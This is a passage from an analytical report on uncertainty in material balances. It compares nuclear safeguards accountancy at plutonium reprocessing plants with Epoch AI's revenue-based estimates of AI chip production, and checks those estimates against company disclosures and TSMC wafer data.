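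A lasting bias cancels when an analyst subtracts one year's MUF from the next, provided that the throughputs are equal and the bias is exactly the same. Only the random errors remain, and the difference between the two MUFs has a standard deviation of 2.5 kg. If someone began taking 8 kg a year in the second year, a test on that difference would detect it about 94% of the time. But the method depends on a very stable bias. If a tenth of the systematic error changes each year, the standard deviation rises to 4.5 kg and the chance of detection falls to 55%. The method also cannot detect someone who takes the same amount every year from the start, because a steady theft has the same effect on MUF as a steady bias.

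Japan's older reprocessing plant at Tokai shows how such discrepancies build up. Lyman recounts that in January 2003 Japan reported that the plant had measured 206 kg, or nearly 3%, less plutonium since 1977 than the estimated amount in the fuel it had received. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to pieces of fuel cladding and 29 kg to radioactive decay into americium. That left 59 kg unexplained, which is more than seven significant quantities. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely. A 1% error lasting the plant's whole life would give a standard deviation of about 70 kg, so the remaining 59 kg could easily be measurement error.

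### More frequent balances

Closing the balance every month instead of every year does not improve detection of a loss spread over the whole year. Shoman summarises a result by Avenhaus and Jaech, who showed that when nobody knows the pattern of such a loss, the best test for a given false alarm rate uses only the sum of the intermediate MUFs, which equals the MUF of a single balance over the whole period. Suppose the plant's sigma-MUF of 27 kg came from twelve independent monthly errors, and someone removed 89 kg in equal monthly amounts. A test on the yearly total would detect this 95% of the time. Twelve separate monthly tests, with thresholds high enough to keep the yearly false alarm rate at 5%, would detect it only about 44% of the time. Dividing the plant into smaller balance areas has the same drawback. Avenhaus and Jaech considered only random errors, but Shoman reports that *Revisiting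 Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (Hamada and Burr, 2013) found that systematic errors do not change the conclusion. Frequent balances can still help detect an abrupt loss and show when and where it happened.

More frequent balances also help to detect a loss in time. The IAEA's goal is to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within a month. Cochran thinks even that is too slow, because the agency estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium compounds into weapon components in one to three weeks. A yearly balance could reveal a loss almost a year late, even if its sigma-MUF were small.

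The usual proposal is near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator closes a balance every week or so by measuring the material inside the running plant. *Near Real Time Accountancy for Sequences of Triple Tank Systems* describes timely detection as the method's main purpose and assumes that the plant still takes a full inventory about once a year.

### Miller and Lyman's criticism

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants. The Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington research and advocacy group, published his paper. Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, revisited the argument in 2005 and concluded that little had improved.

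Miller applied the IAEA's formula for the smallest detectable loss to a plant of Rokkasho's size. With an uncertainty of 1% and one inventory a year, he obtained 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. This is slightly less than the 263 kg above because it implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg instead of 8,000 kg. Lyman describes the 246 kg as the amount that a diversion must exceed before anyone could conclude with 95% certainty that it had occurred. That is too strict, because an apparent loss of about 123 kg would already trigger the alarm. But the chance of detecting the loss of a single significant quantity is about 6%, so Kuperman and colleagues are right to call it minimal.

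The claim that measurement has not improved is weaker. Lyman's main evidence is that the IAEA's expected uncertainty for reprocessing was 1% in 2001, the same as in Miller's paper, and Kuperman and colleagues repeated the point in 2014. But the IAEA has not revised δE since the 1970s, so the figure would have stayed at 1% even if laboratories had halved their errors. The 2022 target values imply about a third of that uncertainty for a well-run modern plant. Even at that lower uncertainty, the detectable loss is 11 significant quantities, so Miller's main conclusion still holds.

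Cochran's version of the criticism depends more on the size of the measurement error. He estimates that a state with a large plant could divert one significant quantity in about a month without detection. This holds for a single month's diversion whether sigma-MUF is 80 kg or 27 kg. If the state continued for a year and took 96 kg, the yearly balance would detect the loss 33% of the time with a sigma-MUF of 80 kg, but 97% of the time with 27 kg.

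Miller also suggested improvements, including weekly balances and better measurement of waste. Better waste measurement would reduce sigma-MUF only slightly at the illustrative plant, where 100 kg of badly measured waste adds only about 1 kg. It would matter more if the operator had been leaving plutonium in the waste unmeasured, because that plutonium would appear directly in MUF.

Weekly balances could in principle meet the goal for an abrupt loss. The plant handles about 154 kg of plutonium a week, so a loss of 5 kg would be detectable even with an uncertainty of 1%. But Lyman points out that a full stocktaking at a large plant, including cleaning out the equipment, takes about a week, so the operator would have to measure the plutonium while it was still in process.

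Suppose 300 kg is in process at any time. With the target values for input and product, the operator would have to measure each weekly inventory to within about 0.6% to detect an 8 kg loss 95% of the time, if the errors at successive inventories are independent. This looks feasible for concentrated solutions in well-calibrated tanks, where the random and systematic target values for volume are 0.2% each. For dilute solutions they are 1% each, not counting errors in sampling or analysis. Fifty-two tests a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would also produce two or three false alarms a year, and raising the threshold to prevent them would require still better measurement. Weekly tests also wouldn't solve the problem of a slow diversion that starts with the first balance.

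### What seals, cameras and process monitoring would have to achieve

Defenders of safeguards can reply that the IAEA supplements accountancy with other measures. Kuperman and colleagues describe its increasing use of containment and surveillance. At some reprocessing plants, seals on tanks of plutonium solution reveal unauthorised withdrawals, and cameras watch the spent fuel pool and the transfer of fuel to the cell where machines chop and dissolve it. Process monitoring adds readings such as tank levels and flows, which inspectors can compare with the values expected in normal operation.

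These measures give another chance to detect a loss, but they do not reduce sigma-MUF. If they work independently of the material balance, the probability that both miss a loss is the product of their separate probabilities of missing it. The table shows the detection probability the other measures would need to bring the overall probability to 95%.

| Plutonium removed in a year, kg | Detected by the balance, sigma-MUF 80 kg | Detected by the balance, sigma-MUF 27 kg | Needed from other measures, sigma-MUF 27 kg |
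|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6% | 9% | 95% |
| 40 | 13% | 44% | 91% |
| 89 | 30% | 95% | none |

Detecting a loss of one significant quantity would therefore depend almost entirely on the other measures. Accountancy contributes substantially only to detecting larger losses.

It is hard to establish whether they can. Hamada and Burr note that accountancy is the only safeguards system whose benefits analysts routinely quantify, and that the benefit of process monitoring is hard to measure. Nobody can yet compare a camera's contribution directly with the 95% in the table. Kuperman and colleagues add that a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks for cameras and seals to cover, and conclude that these measures cannot replace better accountancy. A material balance has the advantage that, as Shoman notes, it requires no assumption about the route the material took out of the plant.

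According to Lyman, a pipe feeding one of the accountability tanks at the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain leaked about 190 kg of plutonium in solution, or 24 significant quantities. Several safety indicators were malfunctioning, and the plant's safeguards department was the first to notice a problem. In March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, it found an abnormal difference between the plutonium shipped to the plant and the amount measured there. This was far too late to meet the one-month goal, although the operator had described its near-real-time accountancy as fully operational four years earlier.

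Rokkasho is a better test of what a plant can achieve when safeguards are designed in from the start. Lyman regarded its system as the state of the art in 2005, when the plant was still in start-up testing, but had seen no report claiming that it could meet the IAEA's detection goals. The system's developers named open cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator as the most important reason for their success. Lyman objects that safeguards matter most where a state might not cooperate. This objection applies especially to seals, cameras and process data, because they depend on access that the operator could obstruct and equipment it could tamper with. If the same operator can also falsify the accounts, the two chances of missing a loss are no longer independent, and even a 95% chance of detection from the other measures would not be enough.

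## Estimating chip production from company revenue

Production is the largest term in a chip balance, and outsiders usually have to estimate it. Few chip designers publish how many AI chips they sell, but the large ones report revenue, so an analyst can estimate the number by dividing revenue by an average price. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, does this for Nvidia, Google, AMD and the Chinese company Cambricon, as described in its *Methodology*. For Amazon and Huawei, it relies mainly on a company statement and on other analysts' figures.

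### Nvidia's H100

For Nvidia, the model is a product of four factors:

units = compute revenue × hardware share × share of the chip type ÷ average price

Nvidia reports its compute revenue every quarter, separately from its networking revenue. A small part of the compute revenue comes from software and cloud services, so Epoch AI counts only 95 to 99% of it as hardware. Epoch AI takes each chip type's share of the revenue mostly from Nvidia's comments to investors, and the chip prices from press reports and analysts.

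In the year to January 2025, for example, Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion. If 97% of this came from hardware, hardware revenue was $99.2 billion. The H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, brought in about 13% of hardware revenue, and the first chips of the new Blackwell generation about 11%. That leaves 76%, or $75.4 billion, for the H100 and the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Epoch AI counts the two together. At an average price of $28,300, Nvidia sold about 2.7 million of them.

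The price is the least certain factor. Epoch AI cites analysts' estimates of $25,000 to $40,000 from March 2024 and one of $20,000 to $23,000 from September 2024. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, and part of what customers pay for the rest of the server counts as compute revenue, so the formula needs compute revenue per chip, which is somewhat higher than the price of a bare chip. Epoch AI uses $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024, a range it adjusted upwards partly to fit a sales figure from Nvidia's chief executive.

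### From ranges to standard deviations

As with a drum's weight and its uranium concentration, the relative variances of independent factors add, whether the formula multiplies or divides by them:

δ²(units) = δ²(revenue) + δ²(hardware share) + δ²(chip share) + δ²(price)

Epoch AI gives ranges instead of standard deviations, so an analyst has to convert them. A 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. Price errors are easiest to describe as ratios, since a price might be 10% too high or too low, so the conversion uses the logarithm:

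δ = ln(upper limit / lower limit) / 3.29

For the H100 price in 2024, ln(32,000/25,000) is 0.247, which gives a δ of 7.5%. For the hardware share, ln(99/95) is 0.041, which gives a δ of 1.3%. Combined in quadrature, the two give 7.6%, nearly all of it from the price.

The published results are more uncertain than this. For the second quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates sales of 648,803 H100s and H200s, with a 90% interval from 552,079 to 761,640. The same conversion gives a standard deviation of 9.8%.

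The difference probably comes from what interval the price ranges represent in the model. If the range of $25,000 to $32,000 is an 80% interval, it is only 2.56 standard deviations wide, and the price error is 9.6%. The pattern is the same for the other Nvidia chips.

| Chip and quarter | Price range | δ if a 90% interval | δ if an 80% interval | δ of published unit count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, Q2 2022 | $10,000–15,000 | 12.3% | 15.8% | 16.0% |
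| H100 and H200, Q2 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | 7.5% | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| B200, Q1 2025 | $33,000–42,000 | 7.3% | 9.4% | 9.6% |
| B300, Q3 2025 | $38,000–49,000 | 7.7% | 9.9% | 9.9% |

The extra width of the published intervals does not seem to come from errors in dividing revenue among chip types. The A100 is the only Nvidia chip in the table for the second quarter of 2022, so no revenue had to be divided, yet its interval is wider by the same proportion. An analyst who treated the price ranges as 90% intervals would therefore understate the model's uncertainty by about a quarter.

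The price and the hardware share already account for the whole published uncertainty, so the model seems to treat each chip type's share of revenue as exact. Epoch AI calls Nvidia's comments on the split fairly specific, but says it may have assigned some revenue to the wrong generation. If the H100's share had an error of 5%, the standard deviation for the second quarter of 2024 would rise from 9.8% to 11.0%.

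### Monte Carlo simulation

Epoch AI calculates its intervals by Monte Carlo simulation, the method that VPSim uses for nuclear plants. For the year to January 2025, one run might draw a hardware share of 96.4% and a price of $30,100, which gives 2.49 million H100s. The next might draw 97.8% and $26,900, which gives 2.83 million. The median of many runs is the published estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the limits of the 90% interval.

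The draws follow a log-normal distribution, in which a price is as likely to be more than 1.2 times its median as it is to be less than the median divided by 1.2. The Nvidia model has used this distribution from the start. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the models for Google and AMD switched to it in January 2026, with a minor effect on the results.

Simulation adds little to a formula as simple as Nvidia's, as at the illustrative uranium plant. It is more useful when a company sells several types of chip. Their shares must add up to 100%, so if the share drawn for one type is too high, the combined share drawn for the others is too low.

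### Google's TPUs

Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and buys them from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders the manufacturing. Neither company publishes the number of chips or the price, so an analyst has to estimate almost every factor:

units = Broadcom's AI chip revenue × custom chip share × Google's share × share of the TPU type ÷ price

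price = production cost / (1 − Broadcom's margin)

Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors in 2025 was about $20 billion. Custom chips made up about 65% of this, or $13 billion, and networking products the rest. Google was by far the largest customer for custom chips. For 2024, Epoch AI could estimate Google's spending by subtracting the purchases of Meta, the other main customer. Meta had disclosed that it spent $987 million, because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. For 2025, Epoch AI relies on the growth of Google's investment and on analysts' estimates, which put Google's spending at $11 to $13 billion.

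Epoch AI estimates a chip's price by adding up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts. It then applies a margin of 50 to 65%, inferred largely from remarks by Broadcom's managers. A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a margin of 60%. At 61% it sells for $2,564, so an error of one percentage point in the margin changes the estimated price by 2.6%.

The next table shows the error budget for the TPU v6e, the main type in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI estimates sales of 729,491 chips, with a 90% interval from 563,130 to 921,157, which gives a standard deviation of 15%. The line for product mix is what remains after subtracting the other variances from the total variance.

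| Source of error | Range | δ | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's spending | $11–13 billion a year | 5.1% | 12% |
| Production cost | $1,600–1,900 | 5.2% | 12% |
| Broadcom's margin | 50–65% | 10.8% | 53% |
| Product mix and everything else | remainder | 7% | 24% |
| **Total** | | **15%** | |

Here the ranges do behave like 90% intervals. Cost and margin together give a price error of 12.0%, close to the 11.7% implied by the published v6e price range of $3,400 to $5,000. The published range is narrower than the $3,200 to $5,400 obtained by combining the extremes, because the lowest cost and the lowest margin rarely occur in the same run.

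The error budget is different for a chip that has just entered production. Epoch AI estimates that 51,254 units of the newer TPU v7 were sold in the same quarter, with an interval from 23,949 to 78,369. The limits are almost equally far from the estimate, so the standard deviation is better calculated from the interval's width than from the logarithms of its limits, and it comes to 32%. Cost, margin and spending are about as uncertain as for the v6e, but the product mix causes more than 80% of the variance. If a new chip makes up 20% of spending instead of 10%, its count doubles, while the older chip's count falls by only a ninth.

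Estimates of the v7's price also differ. Epoch AI's middle estimate is $12,000, and two other reports put it at $12,000 and $13,000, but one semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000, which is below Epoch AI's range of $9,800 to $14,700. If the firm is right, Broadcom delivered about 50% more v7 chips for the same revenue than Epoch AI estimates.

### Which errors persist

A national balance covers several years of production, so it matters whether these errors average out. With a price error of 7.5% in each of eight quarters and equal sales, the error of the total is 2.7% if the price errors are independent and 7.5% if the same error applies to every quarter.

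Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for the H100 and H200 from late 2022 to October 2025 add up to 4.3 million chips. The table shows how much the uncertainty of that total varies under three assumptions.

| Price error | Standard deviation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New each quarter | 150,000 (3.5%) | 4.1–4.6 million |
| New each year | 290,000 (6.7%) | 3.8–4.8 million |
| The same throughout | 440,000 (10.2%) | 3.6–5.1 million |

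Epoch AI states in its methodology that it sets the H100 price range year by year, and in its changelog that the draws are log-normal. It does not state in either place whether the program draws one price for the whole year or a new one each quarter. The quarterly intervals don't show which it does, because a single quarter has the same spread either way. Anyone who wants an interval for the total should check Epoch AI's published code before adding up the simulated quarters.

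The real price error is probably close to the bottom row of the table, however the program treats it. The price ranges for different years rely partly on the same analysts, and all of them include an allowance for servers. If that allowance is too small, every quarter's chip count is too high. Drawing the price error independently for each quarter would make the total look about three times as precise as it is.

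The quarterly figures for Huawei share an error because Epoch AI estimates yearly sales and divides them equally among the quarters. For 2025, the combined estimate for the two main Huawei chips has a standard deviation of about 9% in each quarter, if the errors for the two chips are independent. Epoch AI's interval for the whole year implies a standard deviation of about 10%, whereas four independent quarterly errors would give about 5%.

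Errors can also affect several chip types at once. Epoch AI derives its B300 price range by adding 10 to 20% to its B200 range, so if the B200 price is too high, the B300 price probably is too. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold chips with a total capacity of about 2.4 million H100-equivalents. The standard deviation of this total is 6.7% if the price errors for different chip types are independent, and 9.9% if they all move together.

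The margin is the main concern for TPUs because Epoch AI applies the same range of 50 to 65% to every TPU type since 2024, so a mistake in it would affect all of them in every quarter. If the errors in the margin and in Google's share of spending both persist, they alone give an eight-quarter total a standard deviation of 12%. If the whole 15% error were independent from quarter to quarter, the total's standard deviation would be only 5%.

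Some errors cancel over time. Nvidia's financial year ends in January, so Epoch AI converts its estimates to calendar quarters by assuming that Nvidia sells chips at a constant rate within each financial quarter. If this puts 20,000 chips in March that Nvidia sold in April, the estimate for the first quarter is 20,000 too high and the estimate for the second is 20,000 too low, but the total for the year does not change. Only timing errors at the start and end of the period affect its total, much as a bias shared by both stocktakings at a plant affects only the net change in inventory.

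The simulation cannot include errors that nobody has noticed. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its program had used higher Nvidia prices than intended for 2024 and 2025, which made the chip counts for both years too low. Correcting the mistake would have pushed the total for the H100 and H200 above the number Nvidia had apparently disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total hardly changed. The mistake affected every quarter in the same direction, and none of the published intervals allowed for it.

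### Wrong splits between chip types

Suppose an analyst knows that a company sold 100,000 chips and believes that half were an old type, worth 0.2 H100-equivalents each, and half a new type, worth 0.93. In fact 60,000 were old and 40,000 new. The analyst's count is 10,000 too low for the old type and 10,000 too high for the new type. These errors cancel in the unit total but only partly in computing capacity. The analyst estimates 56,500 H100-equivalents, 15% more than the true figure of 49,200.

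In terms of covariance, the two errors are equal and opposite, which makes their covariance as negative as it can be and the variance of the unit total zero. For capacity, each error has a different weight, and the difference between the weights remains:

error in capacity = 10,000 × (0.93 − 0.2) = 7,300 H100-equivalents

In a revenue model, errors in the split between chip types only partly cancel, even in the total number of chips, because the analyst divides dollars, rather than chips, among the types. Moving a billion dollars from one type to another changes the total number of chips unless both types have the same price. The following table shows what a billion dollars buys at Epoch AI's middle prices.

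| Chip | Price | Chips per $1 billion | H100-equivalents per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 (2025) | $25,700 | 39,000 | 39,000 |
| B200 | $37,200 | 27,000 | 68,000 |
| TPU v5e | $2,700 | 370,000 | 73,000 |
| TPU v6e | $4,060 | 246,000 | 229,000 |

If Google spends a billion dollars on TPU v6e chips and an analyst assigns that money to the v5e, the analyst's estimate of the number of chips it bought will be 50% too high, and the estimate of their capacity will be 68% too low. This is because the v6e costs more per chip but provides far more capacity per dollar.

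A revision of the TPU model shows how large this effect can be. In January 2026, after feedback from experts, Epoch AI changed the model to assume that Google switches to each new TPU generation faster, and lowered its range for Broadcom's margin. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5.3% and their total cost by 2.7%, but their estimated capacity rose by 36%. The old model had assumed transitions that were too slow for several generations in a row, so this error had not averaged out either.

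The choice of unit therefore affects the result of a chip balance. A balance in chips is less sensitive to the split, but it counts a TPU v5e the same as a B200, which has more than twelve times the capacity. A balance in H100-equivalents measures the chips' rated capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines this unit by peak 8-bit operations per second and warns that real performance can differ from the specification.

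### Confidence by company

In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 21%. For Nvidia's main chips, the standard deviation is roughly 10%, because the company reports the relevant revenue directly.

AMD reports revenue from its AI chips and server processors as a single figure. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips brought in 40 to 53% of that revenue in the third quarter of 2025. That range alone gives an error of about 9% in AMD's AI chip revenue, before any uncertainty about prices, whereas Nvidia's revenue figure adds almost no error.

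For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' widely differing estimates instead of using a revenue model. For the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 units, the brokerage Bernstein 350,000 and Bloomberg about 300,000. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 for all Huawei AI chips combined, though it may have counted only those made entirely in China. Epoch AI gives the most weight to SemiAnalysis, whose estimate is the most detailed, and settles on about 600,000.

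Epoch AI's interval of 125,000 to 175,000 units a quarter implies an error of about 10%, no larger than for Nvidia. But the first three estimates have a standard deviation of about 190,000, or 44% of their mean. This resembles the dark uncertainty in nuclear measurements, where independent results disagree by more than their stated errors. Epoch AI calls its intervals "relatively unprincipled" and advises readers not to take them too literally. The 44% figure is a better guide to the real uncertainty, especially for estimates of China's domestic production.

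Cambricon reported selling 117,436 units in 2025 in its annual report, but this includes small chips for other uses. Epoch AI estimates that there were about 7,200 small chips, based on the revenue from them and their 2024 price, which leaves about 110,200 AI chips. If the small chips were 30% cheaper than assumed, there would be about 10,300 of them, and the count of AI chips would fall by only 3%. The computing capacity is much less certain. Epoch AI rates the company's main chip at 0.26 H100-equivalents, but the chip's reported 16-bit speed would imply about 0.35 if it runs twice as fast in 8-bit mode, as most AI chips do.

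The estimates for Amazon have changed the most. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (Josh You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) put sales of Amazon's Trainium2 chip at 2 to 3 million by the end of 2025, based mainly on the size of two data centres. In March 2026, after Amazon had published a figure, Epoch AI cut its estimate from 2.5 million to 1.4 million, well below the earlier range.

Epoch AI still ranks Amazon as the company it is least confident about, but its reasons apply to the older method. With the published figure, the Trainium2 total is probably one of the better estimates, with an error of perhaps 10% from uncertainty about dates and about whether Amazon counted chips on delivery or once they were running. The estimate for Amazon's older chips is far less certain, ranging from 200,000 to 1 million sold in 2024. This uncertainty matters less than it seems, because each older chip has only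 about 30% of a Trainium2's capacity.

### Totals for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the six companies sold chips with a capacity of more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, bringing the total since 2022 to about 20 million. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of that total. If the estimates for Nvidia and for the other companies have independent systematic errors with standard deviations of 10% and 15%, the total has a standard deviation of about 8.5% and a 90% interval of roughly 17 to 23 million. The true total is probably somewhat higher, because Epoch AI leaves out other designers' chips, which it believes make up less than 10% of world capacity.

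Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* puts TPU deliveries in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 chips, about 65% more than in the second. If the standard deviation is 15%, as it was for the v6e a year earlier, the 90% interval is about 625,000 to 1,020,000 chips. Total computing capacity grew faster than the number of chips because more powerful types made up a larger share of deliveries.

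The growth rate is more certain than the number of chips. If Broadcom's margin is higher than Epoch AI assumes, the estimates for both quarters are too high by the same factor, and the 65% increase is unaffected. An error in the product mix would not cancel, because the mix changed between the two quarters.

According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the capacity that chip companies sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate holds through December, sales in 2026 will come to at least 25 million H100-equivalents, more than in all previous years together. If the relative error is still 8.5%, the 90% interval around 25 million runs from about 22 to 29 million. That interval is 7 million H100-equivalents wide, more than half of what the six companies sold in 2025.

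## Checking chip estimates against disclosures and component supply

Epoch AI's intervals allow only for the errors its analysts thought of. A nuclear inspectorate would look for errors they missed by measuring the same items again. For AI chips, the nearest equivalent to a second measurement is a total published by the company that designed them. Nvidia and Amazon have published three such totals.

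| Chips, cumulative | Epoch AI's estimate, millions | Company's figure, millions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | 4.3 | 4 | +8% |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2.54 | 3 | −15% |
| Both Nvidia generations | 6.85 | 7 | −2% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2.5 | 1.4 | +79% |

The Hopper generation includes the H100 and H200, and the Blackwell generation includes the B200 and B300. The Nvidia figures run to October 2025 and exclude the versions made for China. Epoch AI published the Trainium2 estimate in January 2026 and later withdrew it.

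### Nvidia's two generations

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the company's figures in a keynote on 28 October 2025, transcribed in *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025). The combined estimate for the two generations is only 2% too low because the two errors have opposite signs.

Epoch AI would get this pattern if it had assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper by mistake. An error of about $9 billion would explain the whole Hopper excess of some 310,000 chips. But at Blackwell prices, $9 billion corresponds to only about 230,000 chips, half of the 460,000 missing from the Blackwell estimate. To explain the rest, Epoch AI suggests that its Blackwell prices may be too high, or that Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell variants than Epoch AI assumed.

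The errors cancel less when measured in computing capacity, because Epoch AI rates a Blackwell chip at about 2.5 H100-equivalents. The combined estimate is then 10.7 million H100-equivalents, compared with 11.6 million from Nvidia's figures, so it is 7% too low instead of 2%.

The two pairs also give some evidence that price errors persist from quarter to quarter. If they do, the 90% interval for Blackwell is 2.17 to 2.97 million chips, and Nvidia's 3 million lies just outside it. If every chip type had a new price error each quarter, the standard deviation would be only about 100,000 chips, and 3 million would be nearly five standard deviations from the estimate. For Hopper, the disclosed total is 0.7 standard deviations from the estimate if errors persist and about two if they change each quarter. However, the intervals leave out errors in the revenue split, which could have the same effect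 as persistent price errors.

The agreement on Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Epoch AI, Huang also put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI's own split of Nvidia's revenue gives about $126 billion, or $29,000 per chip. Its revenue estimate is 26% above Huang's and its price estimate is 17% above his, so dividing revenue by price to get a chip count cancels most of the difference. The two totals are also not independent, because Epoch AI raised its price assumptions in January 2026 after a corrected program gave a total above Nvidia's.

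Huang's figures also need interpreting. His 6 million Blackwells counted the two processor dies in each package separately. Anyone who missed this would conclude that the estimate was 58% too low. He first said that the 4 million Hoppers excluded China and Asia, and a moment later that they excluded China. If the figure did leave out the rest of Asia, the Hopper estimate may not be too high.

The disclosed figure of four million may be rounded from anything between 3.5 and 4.5 million, a range that includes the estimate. Rounding does not explain the Blackwell gap, because 2.54 million packages contain about 5.1 million dies, which would round to 5 million rather than 6 million. Epoch AI thinks that the head of a listed company would round sales down. If so, Nvidia had shipped at least 3 million Blackwell packages, and the estimate is at least 15% too low.

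### The Trainium2 correction

The error for Amazon's chips was much larger. In January 2026, Epoch AI published quarterly estimates that added up to 2.5 million Trainium2 chips for 2024 and 2025, and said it was "relatively confident" that the total was more than 2 million. On 5 February, Amazon reported "1.4 million chips landed".

Epoch AI had worked mainly from two large data centres that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. It has since set out the reasoning as a model with 90% intervals:

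total = chips at the two sites ÷ (sites' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all chips)

Epoch AI used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that the sites held about 1.03 million chips at the end of 2025. It puts the sites' share of Anthropic's chips at 70 to 85%, and Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips at 60 to 90%, which it calls a rough guess. The resulting estimate for all Trainium2 chips is 1.9 million, with an interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million.

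Amazon's figure lies inside this interval, so the data-centre evidence was consistent with it, but the published estimate was stated with more confidence than that evidence justified. If the count for the two sites is right, they held 74% of all Trainium2 chips, whereas the middle of the assumed ranges implies less than 60%. An analyst who estimates a fleet from its visible part has to guess the size of the rest, and any error in that guess carries into the total.

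A less direct source gave a better estimate. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used the manufacturer's allocation of packaging capacity to forecast that Amazon would receive 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Adding the roughly 300,000 chips that Epoch AI now assigns to 2024 gives 1.4 million.

The correction removed 1.1 million chips, or about 740,000 H100-equivalents, from Epoch AI's totals. Epoch AI now takes Amazon's figure as its estimate, so the difference between the two is zero by construction, and comparing them cannot test the next estimate.

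### How much a few pairs can tell

Estimating random and systematic errors from paired data, as an analyst could do for a plant, requires several pairs from the same method. The Trainium2 estimate came from a different method than the Nvidia estimates, so only the two Nvidia pairs can be analyzed together. Their differences have a mean of about −4% and a standard deviation of about 16%, but with only two pairs, a 90% interval for that standard deviation runs from about 8% to more than 200%. An analyst can therefore use the pairs to identify a badly wrong estimate, but not to predict the likely size of the error in the next one.

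Nobody outside the companies has verified the disclosures either. Nuclear inspectors measure drums themselves, but Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia starts from revenue that Nvidia reports, so the estimate and the disclosed unit total both depend on Nvidia's books. If Nvidia left some sales out of both its revenue and its unit totals, the estimate and the disclosure would still agree. MUF minus D likewise misses material that an operator removes before presenting the opening inventory.

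There is no company figure for Huawei, only outside estimates to compare with each other. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 Ascend chips, Bernstein 700,000 and the US Commerce Department 200,000, a fourfold range. The top two differ more in computing capacity than in number because SemiAnalysis expected mostly the newer 910C, while Bernstein expected equal numbers of the 910C and the older 910B. By Epoch AI's ratings, the SemiAnalysis projection comes to about 550,000 H100-equivalents and Bernstein's to about 390,000.

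If the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely in China, its figure describes a different quantity, and averaging it with the others would be a mistake. The range was narrower for 2024, when three sources put 910B output at 400,000 to 450,000 and the *Financial Times* reported 200,000. The agreement among the three is only weak evidence, since analysts may rely on the same contacts and on each other.

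Even a company's exact unit count can be hard to match with an estimate. Growth rates in Cambricon's annual report for 2025 imply that it produced about 25,000 units in 2024 and sold about 39,000. Epoch AI assumes that the 25,000 were Cambricon's main AI chip and that the other 14,000 sold were small chips for other uses. Outside estimates for the main chip are similar, at 25,000 to 26,000. But Epoch AI describes the 2025 totals as covering all products. If the 2024 production total does too, some or all of the 14,000 may be chips sold from stock, and the match with outside estimates could be a coincidence. Sales to Cambricon's largest customer, probably ByteDance, also support the 25,000 figure. That customer accounted for 79% of revenue, and ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 of the chips, which is 80% of 25,000.

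### Four quarters of wafer estimates

One comparison does have several pairs of estimates from the same two sources. It concerns wafers, the silicon discs that chipmakers cut into dies. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, reports its revenue from wafers made with its 3-nanometre process. Epoch AI divides this revenue by an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer and compares the resulting number of wafers with estimates by SemiAnalysis.

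| 2025 | Epoch AI, thousand wafers | SemiAnalysis, thousand wafers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 244 | 215 | 13% |
| Second quarter | 302 | 285 | 6% |
| Third quarter | 332 | 300 | 11% |
| Fourth quarter | 400 | 385 | 4% |

Epoch AI's figure is higher every quarter. The differences average 8.5%, with a standard deviation of about 4%. The average corresponds to a systematic error and the scatter around it to a random one. If the scatter is independent from quarter to quarter, the average has a standard deviation of about 2%, so a difference of 8.5% is unlikely to be chance. Adding up the quarters barely changes the difference. Epoch AI's total for the year is 1,278,000 wafers, 8% more than SemiAnalysis's 1,185,000.

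The assumed price may explain the average difference. A price of about $21,700 would remove it, and that is within Epoch AI's range of $17,000 to $22,000. To match SemiAnalysis exactly, the price would have to be about $22,700 in the first quarter and $20,800 in the fourth. Epoch AI names its fixed price as a possible cause, because TSMC's mix of customers and process variants changes during the year. If so, part of the apparent random scatter would be real movement in the price.

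The error could equally be in SemiAnalysis's figures. Grubbs' estimator, which divides the random error between two sources, fails here because it gives Epoch AI's figures a negative variance. Four pairs of figures are too few to separate a 4% scatter from the changes in output, which nearly doubled during the year.

### A second balance, in components

An analyst can also check chip counts against the components that the chips contain. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists this among the purposes of a model covering 2024 and 2025. The model has the form of a material balance:

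residual = world supply of a component − amount used by the known designers

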